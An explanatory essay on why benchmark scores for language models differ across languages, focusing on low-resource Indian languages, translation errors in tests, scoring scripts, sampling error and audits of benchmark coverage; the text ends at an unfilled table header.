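# Why language models are tested unevenly across languages, with low-resource Indian languages as the case

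## How a test score in one language is produced

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Benchmarks for the languages of India, which research papers often call "Indic", come in two kinds: translated tests, whose items come from another language, nearly always English, and native tests, whose items were originally written in the language being tested. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) found fourteen papers that evaluated models in Indian languages, and most of the datasets in those papers were direct translations from English.

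Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, reports scores on Global-MMLU, a translated version of a well-known multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that covers 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. The lightweight Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 96.6% in Hindi and 95.4% in Bengali, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model listed, scores 99.4% and 99.2%. If Haiku answered 90% of the English items correctly, it would answer about 86.9% of the Hindi items correctly. The measured gap, the English score minus the Hindi score, would be about three percentage points.

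Haiku may score three points lower in Hindi because it is less capable in that language, and the part of the measured gap that comes from this is the ability gap. But some of the Hindi items may also be badly translated, or the software that reads the answers may misread Hindi replies. Which questions are counted also matters when gaps are this small. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These make up as much as 1.7% of the questions for any one score, nearly three times Fable's whole shortfall in Hindi.

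Scores are also hard to compare over time. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gave Hindi scores of 80.1% to 96.7% of the English score, depending on the model, and in June 2026 the range was 92.4% to 96.8%. Both earlier versions used a different test, a set of professional translations into 14 languages. The newest figures come from new models and a new test, so the percentages alone don't show how much of the rise is due to each.

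### The languages

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution names 22 languages, known as the scheduled languages. The Census of India's *Language* (2018), which reports the 2011 count, adds 99 others with at least 10,000 speakers each. Enumerators had to write down whatever name a person gave for their mother tongue, which the census defines as the language the person's mother spoke to them in childhood. They recorded 19,569 names, which the census office sorted into 121 languages.

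India's census counts 528 million people as Hindi speakers, but only 322 million of them named Hindi itself as their mother tongue. About 51 million named Bhojpuri, 26 million Rajasthani and 16 million Chhattisgarhi. A model's score on a test in standard Hindi is weak evidence of how well it handles the other three.

Almost everyone in India speaks a language from one of four families. The Indo-Aryan branch of Indo-European, which includes Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Maithili, accounts for 78% of the population, and the Dravidian languages of the south, such as Tamil and Telugu, account for just under 20%. The Austro-Asiatic family, which includes Santali, and the Tibeto-Burman family, which includes Bodo and Manipuri, account for about 1% each. Yet 66 of the 121 languages are Tibeto-Burman, and only two of those 66 are scheduled.

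Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and several other languages use the Devanagari script, while Gujarati, Odia and Tamil have scripts of their own. Some languages can be written in more than one script, so whoever writes the test has to choose. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Indian exam questions, lists Ol Chiki as the script of its Santali items but prints the sample items in Devanagari. A model that has seen Santali mainly in one script may do much worse in the other.

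Many of these languages also rely heavily on inflection, a change in a word's form that marks case, number, gender, person or tense. In Marathi, for example, *ghar* means "house" and *gharāt* means "in the house". *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026), a survey of datasets and software for Indian languages, lists this variety of word forms as one reason generic tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, work less well for these languages.

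Speakers of Indian languages mix English into their sentences, as in Hindi *mīṭing postpone ho gaī*, "the meeting got postponed", and many people type Hindi in Latin letters. Anthropic advises users to submit text in its native script for the best results, so a score on Devanagari test items may overstate how well a model works for someone typing in Latin letters.

### How much text a language has

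A low-resource language has little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. Maheshwari and colleagues list word counts from FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in about 1,800 languages other than English, alongside the number of speakers. The last column below is the word count divided by the number of speakers.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (millions) | Speakers (millions) | Words per speaker |
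|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 1,642.9 | 19.4 | 84.7 |
| Marathi | 1,541.2 | 99.1 | 15.6 |
| Gujarati | 934.1 | 60.3 | 15.5 |
| Odia | 333.8 | 42.6 | 7.8 |
| Sanskrit | 16.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Konkani | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Maithili | 14.0 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| Bodo | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dogri | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Santali | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

FineWeb2 has about 150 times as many words per speaker for Marathi as for Santali. Nepali, Marathi, Gujarati and Odia account for 99% of the words in the table, and all ten languages together make up roughly 0.15% of FineWeb2's three trillion words. There is no word count for Rajasthani, which has about 26 million speakers.

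The table's figure of 3.1 million Sanskrit speakers includes people who said they speak it as a second or third language. The Census of India found only 24,821 people with Sanskrit as their mother tongue. *‘Sanskrit-Speaking’ Villages, Faith-Based Development and the Indian Census* (McCartney, 2022) reports that another 1,134,362 people named it as their second language and 1,963,640 as their third, which brings the total to 3,122,823. If the table counted only mother-tongue speakers, Sanskrit would have about 680 words per speaker and would rank first.

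The ratio means very little for Sanskrit, because even the claims to speak it are doubtful. The law forbids enumerators to question an answer, and in one supposedly Sanskrit-speaking village, McCartney met residents who needed prompting to reply when asked their name in Sanskrit.

The other rows hold up better. With mother-tongue counts from the census, Marathi comes to 18.6 words per speaker, Maithili to 1.0 and Santali to 0.1. (Nepali is a special case, since the census found only 2.9 million native speakers in India and most of the rest live in Nepal.)

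The size of the gap between two languages depends heavily on how it is measured. Vaidya and colleagues report that Marathi has 0.154% of all Wikipedia articles and Santali 0.018%, a ratio of less than nine to one. Measured by words in FineWeb2, the ratio is over 1,900 to one. Labels also vary between papers. Maheshwari and colleagues class Marathi as low-resource, while Vaidya and colleagues put it in the top group of Indian languages by model performance. Marathi has far less data than English but far more than Santali, so a claim about "low-resource languages" needs to specify the comparison.

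### One item, from exam paper to score

Maheshwari and colleagues include this Marathi question among their sample items: *Puḍhīlpaikī koṇte nāṭak Vijay Teṇḍulkar yānnī lihile nāhī?* ("Which of the following plays did Vijay Tendulkar not write?"). The options are (a) *Gṛhastha*, (b) *Sūryāsta*, (c) *Bebī* and (d) *Śrīmant*, and the answer key gives (b). Option (c) is the English word "baby" written in Devanagari.

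A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so the lemma of *lihile*, "wrote", is *lihiṇe*, "to write". A part-of-speech tag labels a word as a noun, verb and so on, often with its grammatical features, so *nāṭak*, "play", gets the tag "noun, neuter, singular". A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with lemmas, tags and the grammatical relations between words. A simplified treebank entry for this question would look like this:

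| Word | Meaning | Lemma | Part of speech | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *puḍhīlpaikī* | from among the following | *puḍhīl* | adjective with postposition | limits the choice |
| *koṇte* | which | *koṇtā* | determiner, neuter singular | belongs to *nāṭak* |
| *nāṭak* | play | *nāṭak* | noun, neuter singular | object of *lihile* |
| *Vijay Teṇḍulkar* | (name) | same | proper noun | subject of *lihile* |
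| *yānnī* | he (respectful), as the doer | *hā* | pronoun | takes up the subject |
| *lihile* | wrote | *lihiṇe* | verb, past, neuter singular | main verb |
| *nāhī* | not | *nāhī* | negative | negates *lihile* |

In a Marathi question asking which play a playwright wrote, the verb agrees with the play, not the playwright. Replacing "play" with "novel" (*kādambarī*, which is feminine) also requires changing *koṇte* ("which") to *koṇtī* and *lihile* ("wrote") to *lihilī*. In English, only the noun changes. Filling nouns into a fixed sentence to make test items will therefore produce errors in Marathi that it never produces in English.

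The item comes from UGC-NET, the national exam used to decide who may teach at Indian universities or enter a PhD programme. Maheshwari and colleagues took the exam papers from the official website, extracted the text with character-recognition software, had native speakers correct it, and matched each question to the official answer key. A later check of a 5% sample found 71 errors in 10,427 words, or 0.68%. This question and its options total twelve words, so if errors fall at random, the item has about an 8% chance of containing at least one. Most such errors do no harm, but a wrong letter in the title of a play might.

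The researchers then create the prompt, the text that the model receives, by putting the Marathi question and its four options into a template with English instructions. The instructions name the language and tell the model to reply with one letter only. The model then generates its reply token by token.

Software can then determine the model's answer in more than one way. It can search the generated text for an option letter. A model that replies "B" gets the point, but one that replies *Sūryāsta*, which is also correct, may not, because the reply contains no option letter. Alternatively, the software can ignore the generated text and take whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability. This always yields an answer, even if the model would have written something else entirely. Maheshwari and colleagues describe their set-up the first way in one place and the second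 way in another, so readers cannot be sure which method produced the scores.

Finally, the item is scored 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Marathi score is the average over 1,245 such items. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

### What can open a gap

At least seven things can make a model's score in one language differ from its score in English: its ability in the language, the wording of the items, their content, the scoring, contamination, the prompt settings, and chance. Bad wording and bad scoring, discussed above, usually lower the score.

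It is easy to confuse a model's knowledge of a subject with its ability in a language. A model that misses the Tendulkar question may read Marathi well but know nothing about Marathi theatre. If it also misses the question in English, the problem is probably its knowledge rather than its Marathi. Translated tests have the reverse problem, because a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law, however good the Marathi. Localization, which changes names, places, units and assumptions to suit local readers, can fix some of these questions, but not one that is specifically about American law.

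Contamination is the presence of test items, or translations of them, in a model's training data. It can widen or narrow the measured gap between languages. If the English original of a test has been on the web for years, a model may reproduce memorised answers in English but not in Hindi, which widens the gap. But it may also match the Hindi question to the English original and reproduce the answer, which narrows the gap without any better command of Hindi. Native tests can also be contaminated, since the UGC-NET papers and their answer keys were on a public website too.

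Anthropic ran its models with adaptive thinking, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, at the highest effort level. Maheshwari and colleagues switched thinking off for one model, set it low for another, and capped the replies of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) at 50 tokens. A strong result with Anthropic's settings may not carry over to a cheap, fast chatbot with settings like those Maheshwari and colleagues used. They also tried prompts in other languages and saw no meaningful change, so the language of the instructions seems to matter less, at least in this benchmark.

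### The arithmetic of faulty items

A little algebra shows how much damage bad items can do. Let *f* be the share of faulty items in a test, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *g* the share of faulty items for which it gets credit anyway. Then

observed score = (1 − *f*)*a* + *fg*.

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the sound items in both English and Hindi. The English test has no faulty items, so the model scores 95%. In the Hindi test, one item in ten is faulty and the model never gets credit for those, so it scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The scores differ by 9.5 points even though the model is equally able in both languages.

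The loss from faults is *f*(*a* − *g*), so it grows with the model's accuracy, *a*. If guessing earns credit on a quarter of the faulty items (*g* = 0.25), the model with 95% accuracy loses 7 points and one with 40% accuracy loses 1.5. As models improve, faults that once had little effect on scores can come to account for most of the measured gap. Faults can also hide a gap in ability. If a clumsy translation gives away the answer, *g* is close to 1 and the faulty items raise the score.

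The formula also allows a rough check on the Claude figures. If faulty items never earn credit and Haiku is equally able in both languages, faults in 3.4% of the Hindi items would explain Haiku's entire shortfall. But Fable lost only 0.6% on the same test. Unless Fable is better in Hindi than in English, only about 0.6% of the items can be so faulty that no model gets credit for them, and most of Haiku's loss must have another source.

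That source need not be poor Hindi in the ordinary sense. A strong model can often infer what a bad translation was meant to say, or may have memorized the English original, so the same faulty item can cause Haiku to fail but not Fable. The excluded questions add more uncertainty. I would conclude from the calculation only that a test full of broken items is an unlikely explanation.

### Chance

Even a flawless test is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. The standard error gives the typical size of the accident. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items it is

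√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 3.2 points for a test of 250 items and 2.1 points for one of 577 items, the size of the Odia set in *INDICPARAM*. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 50% on 250 items is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 56%. At 85.5%, the score from the example above, the standard error falls to 2.2 points for 250 items and 1.5 points for 577.

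Scores on small subsets are much less reliable. Only about six of the Gujarati items in *INDICPARAM* test grammar and language rather than facts, so each item moves the score by almost 17 points. On these items, *INDICPARAM* reports 83.3% for a mid-sized Mistral model and 33.3% for Gemini 2.5, the best model overall. The sample is too small to support any conclusion about how well either model handles Gujarati grammar.

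Adding items shrinks the standard error but doesn't correct the error caused by faulty items. With 10,000 items, one in ten of them faulty, the 95% model still shows a gap of about 9.5 points, and the small error bar can make that gap look reliable.

The gap between a model's English and Hindi scores is uncertain because both scores have sampling error. If the two tests use different questions, these errors combine. With 250 items in each test and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points, so a gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance. Translated tests allow a more precise comparison because every Hindi item has an English counterpart. Suppose a model gets 212 of 250 items right in English and 200 in Hindi, a gap of 4.8 points. Treating the two as separate samples gives a standard error of 3.4 points. But if the model got 20 items right only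 in English and 8 only in Hindi, only these 28 items contribute to the gap, and the standard error drops to 2.1 points. This calculation requires item-by-item results, which are not included in the percentages Anthropic publishes for Hindi.

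## Which languages are tested, and on which abilities

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Pratik Joshi and four colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much text and labelled data each one had. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that builds software for human language.) From class 5 down to class 0, they are the Winners, the Underdogs, the Rising Stars, the Hopefuls, the Scraping-Bys and the Left-Behinds. English was a Winner, and nearly nine in ten of the languages were Left-Behinds. A language's class reflects how much data developers have to work with, but not whether anyone has tested a model in it.

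*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six classes to study testing. It collects 51 benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of the 51 benchmarks, 22 consist at least partly of datasets that already existed.

This reuse can make a language look better tested than it is. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, includes Hindi and is also part of the larger suites XTREME, XTREME-R, XGLUE and MEGA. Someone counting benchmarks would count the same set of Hindi questions five times. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore count each dataset once per language. Below, an "entry" means one dataset in one language, such as XNLI in Hindi.

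The team had the model Claude Opus 4.6 read each benchmark's paper and list its datasets and languages. For each dataset, the model also recorded whether the content was translated, whether native speakers had worked on the annotation, and whether the content reflected the local culture. It gave a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each answer. Human reviewers then checked the answers against the papers and corrected them. Review was compulsory for some missing or uncertain values. The team doesn't report how often the reviewers overruled the model, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

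### What the audit found

The table below uses figures from an April 2026 draft of the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues. The fourth column is the number of entries divided by the number of languages. The last two columns give the share of each class's entries that test the abilities named.

| Class | Languages | Entries | Entries per language | Translation or classification | Coding, safety or following instructions |
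|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 10 | 359 | 36 | 16% | 24% |
| Underdogs | 21 | 427 | 20 | 16% | 20% |
| Rising Stars | 28 | 470 | 17 | 21% | 13% |
| Hopefuls | 17 | 344 | 20 | 28% | 9% |
| Scraping-Bys | 76 | 638 | 8 | 31% | 6% |
| Left-Behinds | 67 | 177 | 3 | 54% | 3% |

The two lowest classes contain 65% of the languages, but tests of these languages usually cover few abilities. The Winners have a median of 14 task categories each, while the 160 languages in the three lowest classes typically have one to three. That range is probably too low for the Hopefuls, which average 20 datasets each. For the Left-Behinds, more than half of all entries test translation or classification (sorting texts by sentiment or topic). Coding, safety and instruction following each make up about 1% of their entries, or roughly two entries per ability across all 67 languages.

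A later version of the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues misstates one of its main figures, the share of languages that appear in only one dataset. It gives the share as 36% in one place and "48 of 219 languages (37%)" in another, but 48 of 219 is 22%. In the April draft, 82 languages (37%) appear in only one *benchmark* and 48 (22%) in only one *dataset*, so the later version seems to have mixed the two. The other 34 of those 82 languages appear in more than one dataset, all within a single benchmark.

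The count of safety tests has a similar problem. The text of both versions gives a total of "roughly 25" safety entries, but the regional chart in the April draft adds up to 104. The smaller number may be the count for the Winners alone, which is about 25. Even in the larger total, the poorest languages, the 143 Scraping-Bys and Left-Behinds, have about eight safety entries between them.

### Where the questions come from

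Of about 2,400 entries, 56% are translations from English, 36% are original and 8% are partly adapted. But 53% of the datasets are original and only 35% are translations. The shares differ because a translated dataset covers more languages, roughly 16 on average compared with about seven for an original one.

Translated tests are most common for languages with the least data. Native content makes up about 20% of the entries for these languages, called Left-Behinds, and about 40% for Winners, the languages with the most data. If a Left-Behind language has one translated dataset and no other tests, contamination of that dataset would leave no reliable evidence of how well models handle the language.

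Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks include information about where their annotators come from or other parts of their background, and 17 include what annotators were paid. Researchers created most of the datasets, while volunteers and crowdworkers created only a small share. Native speakers annotated about half of the South Asian entries, which is a comparatively high share.

A description of a whole dataset may be wrong for one of its languages. The makers of a dataset may advertise careful adaptation by native speakers, yet add one language later by machine translation, with one person checking the result. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) makes this point about safety data and therefore assesses each language in a dataset separately. Uppadhyay and colleagues also count languages separately, but they judge translation and annotation once per dataset, so they could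 miss a language added this way.

### Indian languages

Hindi is among the most tested languages in the world. According to the April draft, Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the 51 benchmarks. South Asia has 636 entries for 43 languages, nearly as many per language as Europe.

Part of this may come from the choice of benchmarks. By my count, 15 of the 51 are specifically for Indian languages, and most of the team works at Microsoft Research India. The selection is also small compared with that of *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), which covers more than 2,000 benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. A language with a single dataset in the audit may well have others outside it.

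Even in this favourable sample, South Asia has 98 entries for sentiment and classification but only 11 for coding and 4 for safety. So at most four of its 43 languages have a safety test among the 51 benchmarks. Small language families are also poorly covered. The audit includes only eight Sino-Tibetan languages, while India's census lists 66 from the family's Tibeto-Burman branch alone.

Vaidya and colleagues list which Indian languages the fourteen papers in their survey tested, and on which abilities. The table below follows their list but leaves out image captioning. The last column adds examples from Kumar and colleagues, Maheshwari and colleagues' exam benchmark, and XNLI. "Inference" means judging whether one sentence follows from another, and "names" means finding the people, places and organisations in a text.

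| Language | Inference | Classification | Names | Translation | Summaries | Questions | Examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Assamese, Odia | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | names |
| Urdu | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | inference |
| Nepali | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – | exam questions |
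| Maithili | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | names, exam questions |
| Santali | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | names, exam questions |
| Bodo | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | hate speech, exam questions |
| Konkani | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | exam questions |
| Dogri | – | – | – | – | – | – | translation, exam questions |

A dash means only that the fourteen papers include no such test. Some "yes" marks have less support than others. Only one project in those papers, a suite called IndicGenBench, goes much beyond the twelve most widely spoken languages, so every "yes" for Konkani comes from either IndicGenBench or the exam benchmark. A mistake in either one matters more than a mistake in one of the many projects that tested Hindi.

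Some of these abilities are also tested mainly on one or two kinds of text. Kumar and colleagues found that research on sentiment and hate speech in Indian languages relies mainly on social media, and research on summarization relies mainly on news and legal texts. A good score for summarizing Hindi news is weak evidence that a model can summarize a Hindi medical leaflet.

This coverage looks better when measured by population than by number of languages. The twelve largest languages in the table account for about 93% of India's population, according to the 2011 census, but only 10% of its 121 languages. The census counts 206 million people under Hindi who named another mother tongue, and excluding them lowers the population share to about 76%. Many of them also read standard Hindi, so the share these tests serve is somewhere between 76% and 93%.

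### Why the coverage is uneven

Much of the work of building a test has to be repeated for each language. A team that has written 1,000 questions in Marathi can translate them into Santali instead of writing new ones, but someone who reads Santali well must still check all 1,000. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) attribute the lack of test data in low-resource languages to a shortage of professional annotators, and they study machine translation as a substitute. According to Kumar and colleagues, the IndiSentiment140 team ran an English sentiment dataset through Google Translate to produce versions in 22 Indian languages.

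Reusing old datasets is cheaper still, but it limits a new suite to the languages those datasets cover, so the suite will leave out Dogri if none of them includes it. English tests also determine which abilities get tested. For example, the Indian startup Sarvam has released GSM8K-Indic, BoolQ-Indic, TriviaQA-Indic and MMLU-Indic, which are Indian-language versions of well-known English tests.

Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores, give developers little reason to work on the smallest languages. *The State of Multilingual AI*, an essay by the researcher Sebastian Ruder, discusses the leaderboard for XTREME, which had 9 tasks and 40 languages. Most tasks covered only a few languages, mainly those with more data, so the average score did not show which languages had been tested.

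A small language can have little effect on a test suite's overall score. Suppose a suite has nine equally weighted tasks, and one language appears in only one of them, alongside 39 other languages. That language contributes 1/360 of the total score. If a model's accuracy in it fell from 80% to zero, the overall score would drop by only 0.2 points, and a developer could gain more than that by improving slightly in Hindi.

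*GlobalBench* attributes the gaps in language technology partly to incentives of this kind. It proposes a leaderboard that instead tracks how useful the technology is per speaker and how evenly the benefits are spread, and that rewards work on the most under-served languages. Weighting languages by number of speakers gives Hindi more than 300 times the weight of Bodo, so the choice between that and equal weighting matters a great deal.

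### Breadth and validity

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the datasets covering the most languages tend to rely most on translation and reflect local culture least. Kumar and colleagues describe the same trade-off for Indian languages, because translation makes it easy to add languages but can miss how people in India speak and what they know.

The Bible test in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation for 1,600 languages, is an extreme case of breadth. It covers 1,561 language varieties, but only one kind of text. The researchers also use two other test sets with more varied subjects, because a Bible test doesn't measure how well a system translates anything else. The Bible may also be unusually easy to translate, since it is among the few long texts available in many small languages and a model may well have seen it in training.

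Still, there is a good case for broad, shallow suites because they can reveal outright failure at low cost. If a model cannot translate a simple sentence into Santali, there is little point in paying experts to write a Santali coding test for it. Using the same sentences for Santali and Bodo also lets us compare results between them, which two unrelated native tests do not. If a language has no other test, there is usually no evidence at all of how well models handle it without such a suite.

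This argument is much stronger for low scores than for high ones. Near-total failure on easy sentences is a strong warning, provided that someone has checked the test's wording and script. A high score on the same sentences doesn't show whether the model can follow instructions in Santali, answer a question about local law or refuse a dangerous request, so a broad suite isn't proof that a model "supports" 200 languages.

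The trade-off is also less strict than it sounds, because much of it comes from the cost of writing native questions. Maheshwari and colleagues avoided that cost in Bodo, Dogri, Konkani and Santali by using questions that Indian examiners had already written. But this works only for subjects that appear in exams, so it can't be used to test, for example, whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Dogri.

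## What goes wrong when English tests are translated

More than half of the test entries in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues are translations from English. To make and use such a test, a team picks English questions, translates them by machine or by hand, checks the translations, and scores models' answers against the English answer key. A mistake at any of these steps can widen or narrow the measured gap between English and the other language.

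### The English originals

Errors in an English test carry over into every translation. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems in English, and MGSM contains 250 of them with translations into ten languages. In one problem, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah earns, and both salaries then rise by 40%. Their new combined salary is about $99,077, but the answer key gives $95,200, which is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found this error in MGSM, as described in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, and reworded 22 of the 250 English questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous.

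A translator who notices such an error may quietly fix it, and then the translated question no longer matches the English one. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that language models did this when translating a programming test. The paper is by the chipmaker NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

Other questions are correct but assume familiarity with life in one part of the world. MMLU is the English test behind the Global-MMLU scores that Anthropic publishes. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found that 28% of the MMLU questions they sampled need culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that need geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A model that does well on these questions in Odia may still be unable to answer questions about land records in Odisha.

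American content doesn't necessarily widen the measured gap between English and Odia, because the model faces the same questions in both languages. It widens the gap only if the model learned the facts in English and can't use them in Odia. The effect on rankings is less clear. Singh and colleagues found that models' rankings change on culturally specific questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings in five Nordic and Baltic languages hardly differ between these questions and the rest. But the largest of its 29 models are more than 40 times the size of the smallest, and almost any test would rank such different models in roughly the same order.

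### Translation

The professional translators who produced MGSM changed the meaning of some questions. Machine translations have similar faults. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines tests machine-translated into European languages with DeepL. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) examines existing Ukrainian tests. The table gives examples from all three studies.

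| English | Translation | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "every second glass" costs 60% of the price | German: each additional glass | The correct total changes | Peter and colleagues |
| How many girls are not in the girl scouts? | German: how many are? | The question asks for the opposite | Peter and colleagues |
| "Wrong", as a moral judgment | French: *faux*, "incorrect" | A moral question becomes a factual one | Thellmann and colleagues |
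| cubic feet | Slovenian: cubic metres | The calculation no longer works | Thellmann and colleagues |
| "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral | Ukrainian: "only me" | The option makes no sense | Yukhymenko and colleagues |

In most of these cases the English answer key is now wrong, so a model that reads the translation correctly loses the point.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found similar problems when they gave language models a generic instruction to translate ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The word "except" can get lost, which reverses the correct answer. The translations of "increase" and "decrease" can be too similar to tell apart. One genetics question offers the choices R, rr, Rr and RR. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so the last three all become रर when written in Devanagari.

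A translation's grammar can also reveal the answer. Winogrande is a test in which the model fills a blank with one of two nouns. In one item, people worried that wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ___ was not ruined. Yukhymenko and colleagues found a Ukrainian version in which the verb has a neuter ending. The Ukrainian word for "bed" is neuter and the word for "blanket" is feminine, so the ending shows that the answer is "bed".

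Translating an English test item into Hindi can give away the answer through verb agreement. If the item asks the model to choose between *bistar* ("bed", masculine) and *razāī* ("quilt", feminine), the translator has to use either *huā* or *huī*, and each fits only one of the nouns. A model could then get the item right by knowing Hindi agreement, without the reasoning that the English item tests. Yukhymenko and colleagues solved the same problem in Ukrainian by printing all the possible verb endings, though no Ukrainian would write the sentence that way.

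Some tasks in English tests are impossible in other languages. Tests of instruction following often include rules that software can check, such as "write everything in capital letters". Nobody can follow that rule in Bengali or Tamil script, which have no capital letters. For *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted 541 English prompts to 30 languages, including Bengali, Nepali and Urdu. They changed rules that don't fit a script and localized the content, for example by turning a story about Thanksgiving into one about Diwali. The scoring software may need changes too, as NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found with IndicIFEval, a test of instruction following in Indian languages.

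Zeng and colleagues report that machine-translated prompts understate accuracy by 7 to 22% compared with localized ones, but their detailed results are weaker than that suggests. They made both versions in only five languages, none of them Indian, and found little difference in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models averaged 22.1% on the localized prompts and 19.8% on the machine-translated ones, a difference of 2.4 points, or 11% of the higher score. The localized prompts also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from translation errors.

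### Checking

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated several English tests into Indian languages and measured how well automatic checking works. A language model scored each translation from 0 to 100, and any translation that scored below 98 went back for correction. About 90% passed the first time, and nearly half of the rest passed after correction. The number of translations with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

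However, all of those figures come from the model judge, whose verdicts are informative but far from reliable. Native speakers reviewed a random fifth of the translations it had accepted and considered only 73.1% of them valid. They also reviewed all the translations it had rejected and found that 45% needed no changes.

The team put the reviewers' corrections into the released tests, but nobody reviewed the other four-fifths of the accepted translations. If the sample is representative, about 21% of all the accepted translations still have a fault (0.8 × 26.9%). Many of these faults may be harmless, since one of the most common was an English term left untranslated. But if a quarter of them made their items unanswerable, a strong model's score could fall by about five points.

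The results also varied widely by language. Reviewers judged 95.9% of translations valid in Nepali, 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil. But Nepali reviewers also edited 60.3% of the items they saw, so some of the variation may come from reviewers applying different standards.

Fluency ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of review, because a sentence can read smoothly and still contain the wrong scientific term. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, reports that crowd workers rated 150 machine-translated test items about 2.7 out of 3 for fluency on average. Yet one Icelandic version of ARC-Challenge translates "bi-flagellate" as *tvíflagella*, which is not an Icelandic word.

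Software that looks for translation errors is cheaper than human review but often misses them. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) uses one such program, xCOMET-XXL, to compare tests translated by DeepL, ChatGPT and Google Translate. In their study of translation errors, Thellmann and colleagues had professional linguists mark the errors in 225 translated items. They measured how well automatic methods matched these marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28 and GPT-5.2 0.55. Some of the disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends.

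Another common check is back-translation, in which software translates the item back into English for comparison with the original. This misses any mistranslation that turns back into the original wording. The French *faux* from the table above could easily come back as "wrong", and the error would go unnoticed. *IndicMMLU-Pro* (2025), a translated test in nine Indian languages, used both back-translation and 13 human proofreaders, an average of fewer than two per language.

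Anthropic's Hindi and Bengali scores come from Global MMLU. According to Yukhymenko and colleagues, people corrected only about 20% of the test's machine-translated text, and the questions and answers were put through Google Translate separately. The company Cohere also offers a human-verified version, Global MMLU Lite, which now includes Odia. Cohere's *Global MMLU* page lists 6,000 samples for the Lite version in 23 languages, or about 260 per language. Such small samples give wide error bars, so a team with a fixed budget often has to choose between that imprecision and the unknown faults of a larger test.

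### The MGSM correction

Peter and colleagues at Google show how much these faults can matter. They gave eleven models the 250 MGSM questions in English and ten other languages: Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The prompt told the model to explain its reasoning and then write a whole number after the word for "Answer" in the question's language. A widely used script from the data science site Kaggle found that word and took the last number after it.

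Every model scored above 94% in English and lower in the other languages. GPT-5 scored 92.4% in Telugu but only 80.0% in French, although French has far more text for a model to learn from. Most of the other models also did badly in French, which suggested that the test was at fault.

Part of the problem was the scoring script, which treated a dot as a decimal point and so read "2.000", a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. Models also often answered Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, so a correct answer of ৪২ did not match the "42" in the answer key. The researchers wrote a new script that takes the last number in the reply, removes the separators and converts Bengali numerals to the digits 0 to 9. This works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number, so a test with decimal answers would need different rules.

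The researchers also repaired translated questions that most of the strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate each question again and used Gemini to check that no facts had changed. If models still couldn't solve the new version, the researchers repeated the process or, if the English was ambiguous, reworded it.

The next table shows accuracy in percent with each repair alone and with both. The last column is the gap to English after both repairs.

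| Model and language | Original | New script only | New questions only | Both | English, both | Gap left |
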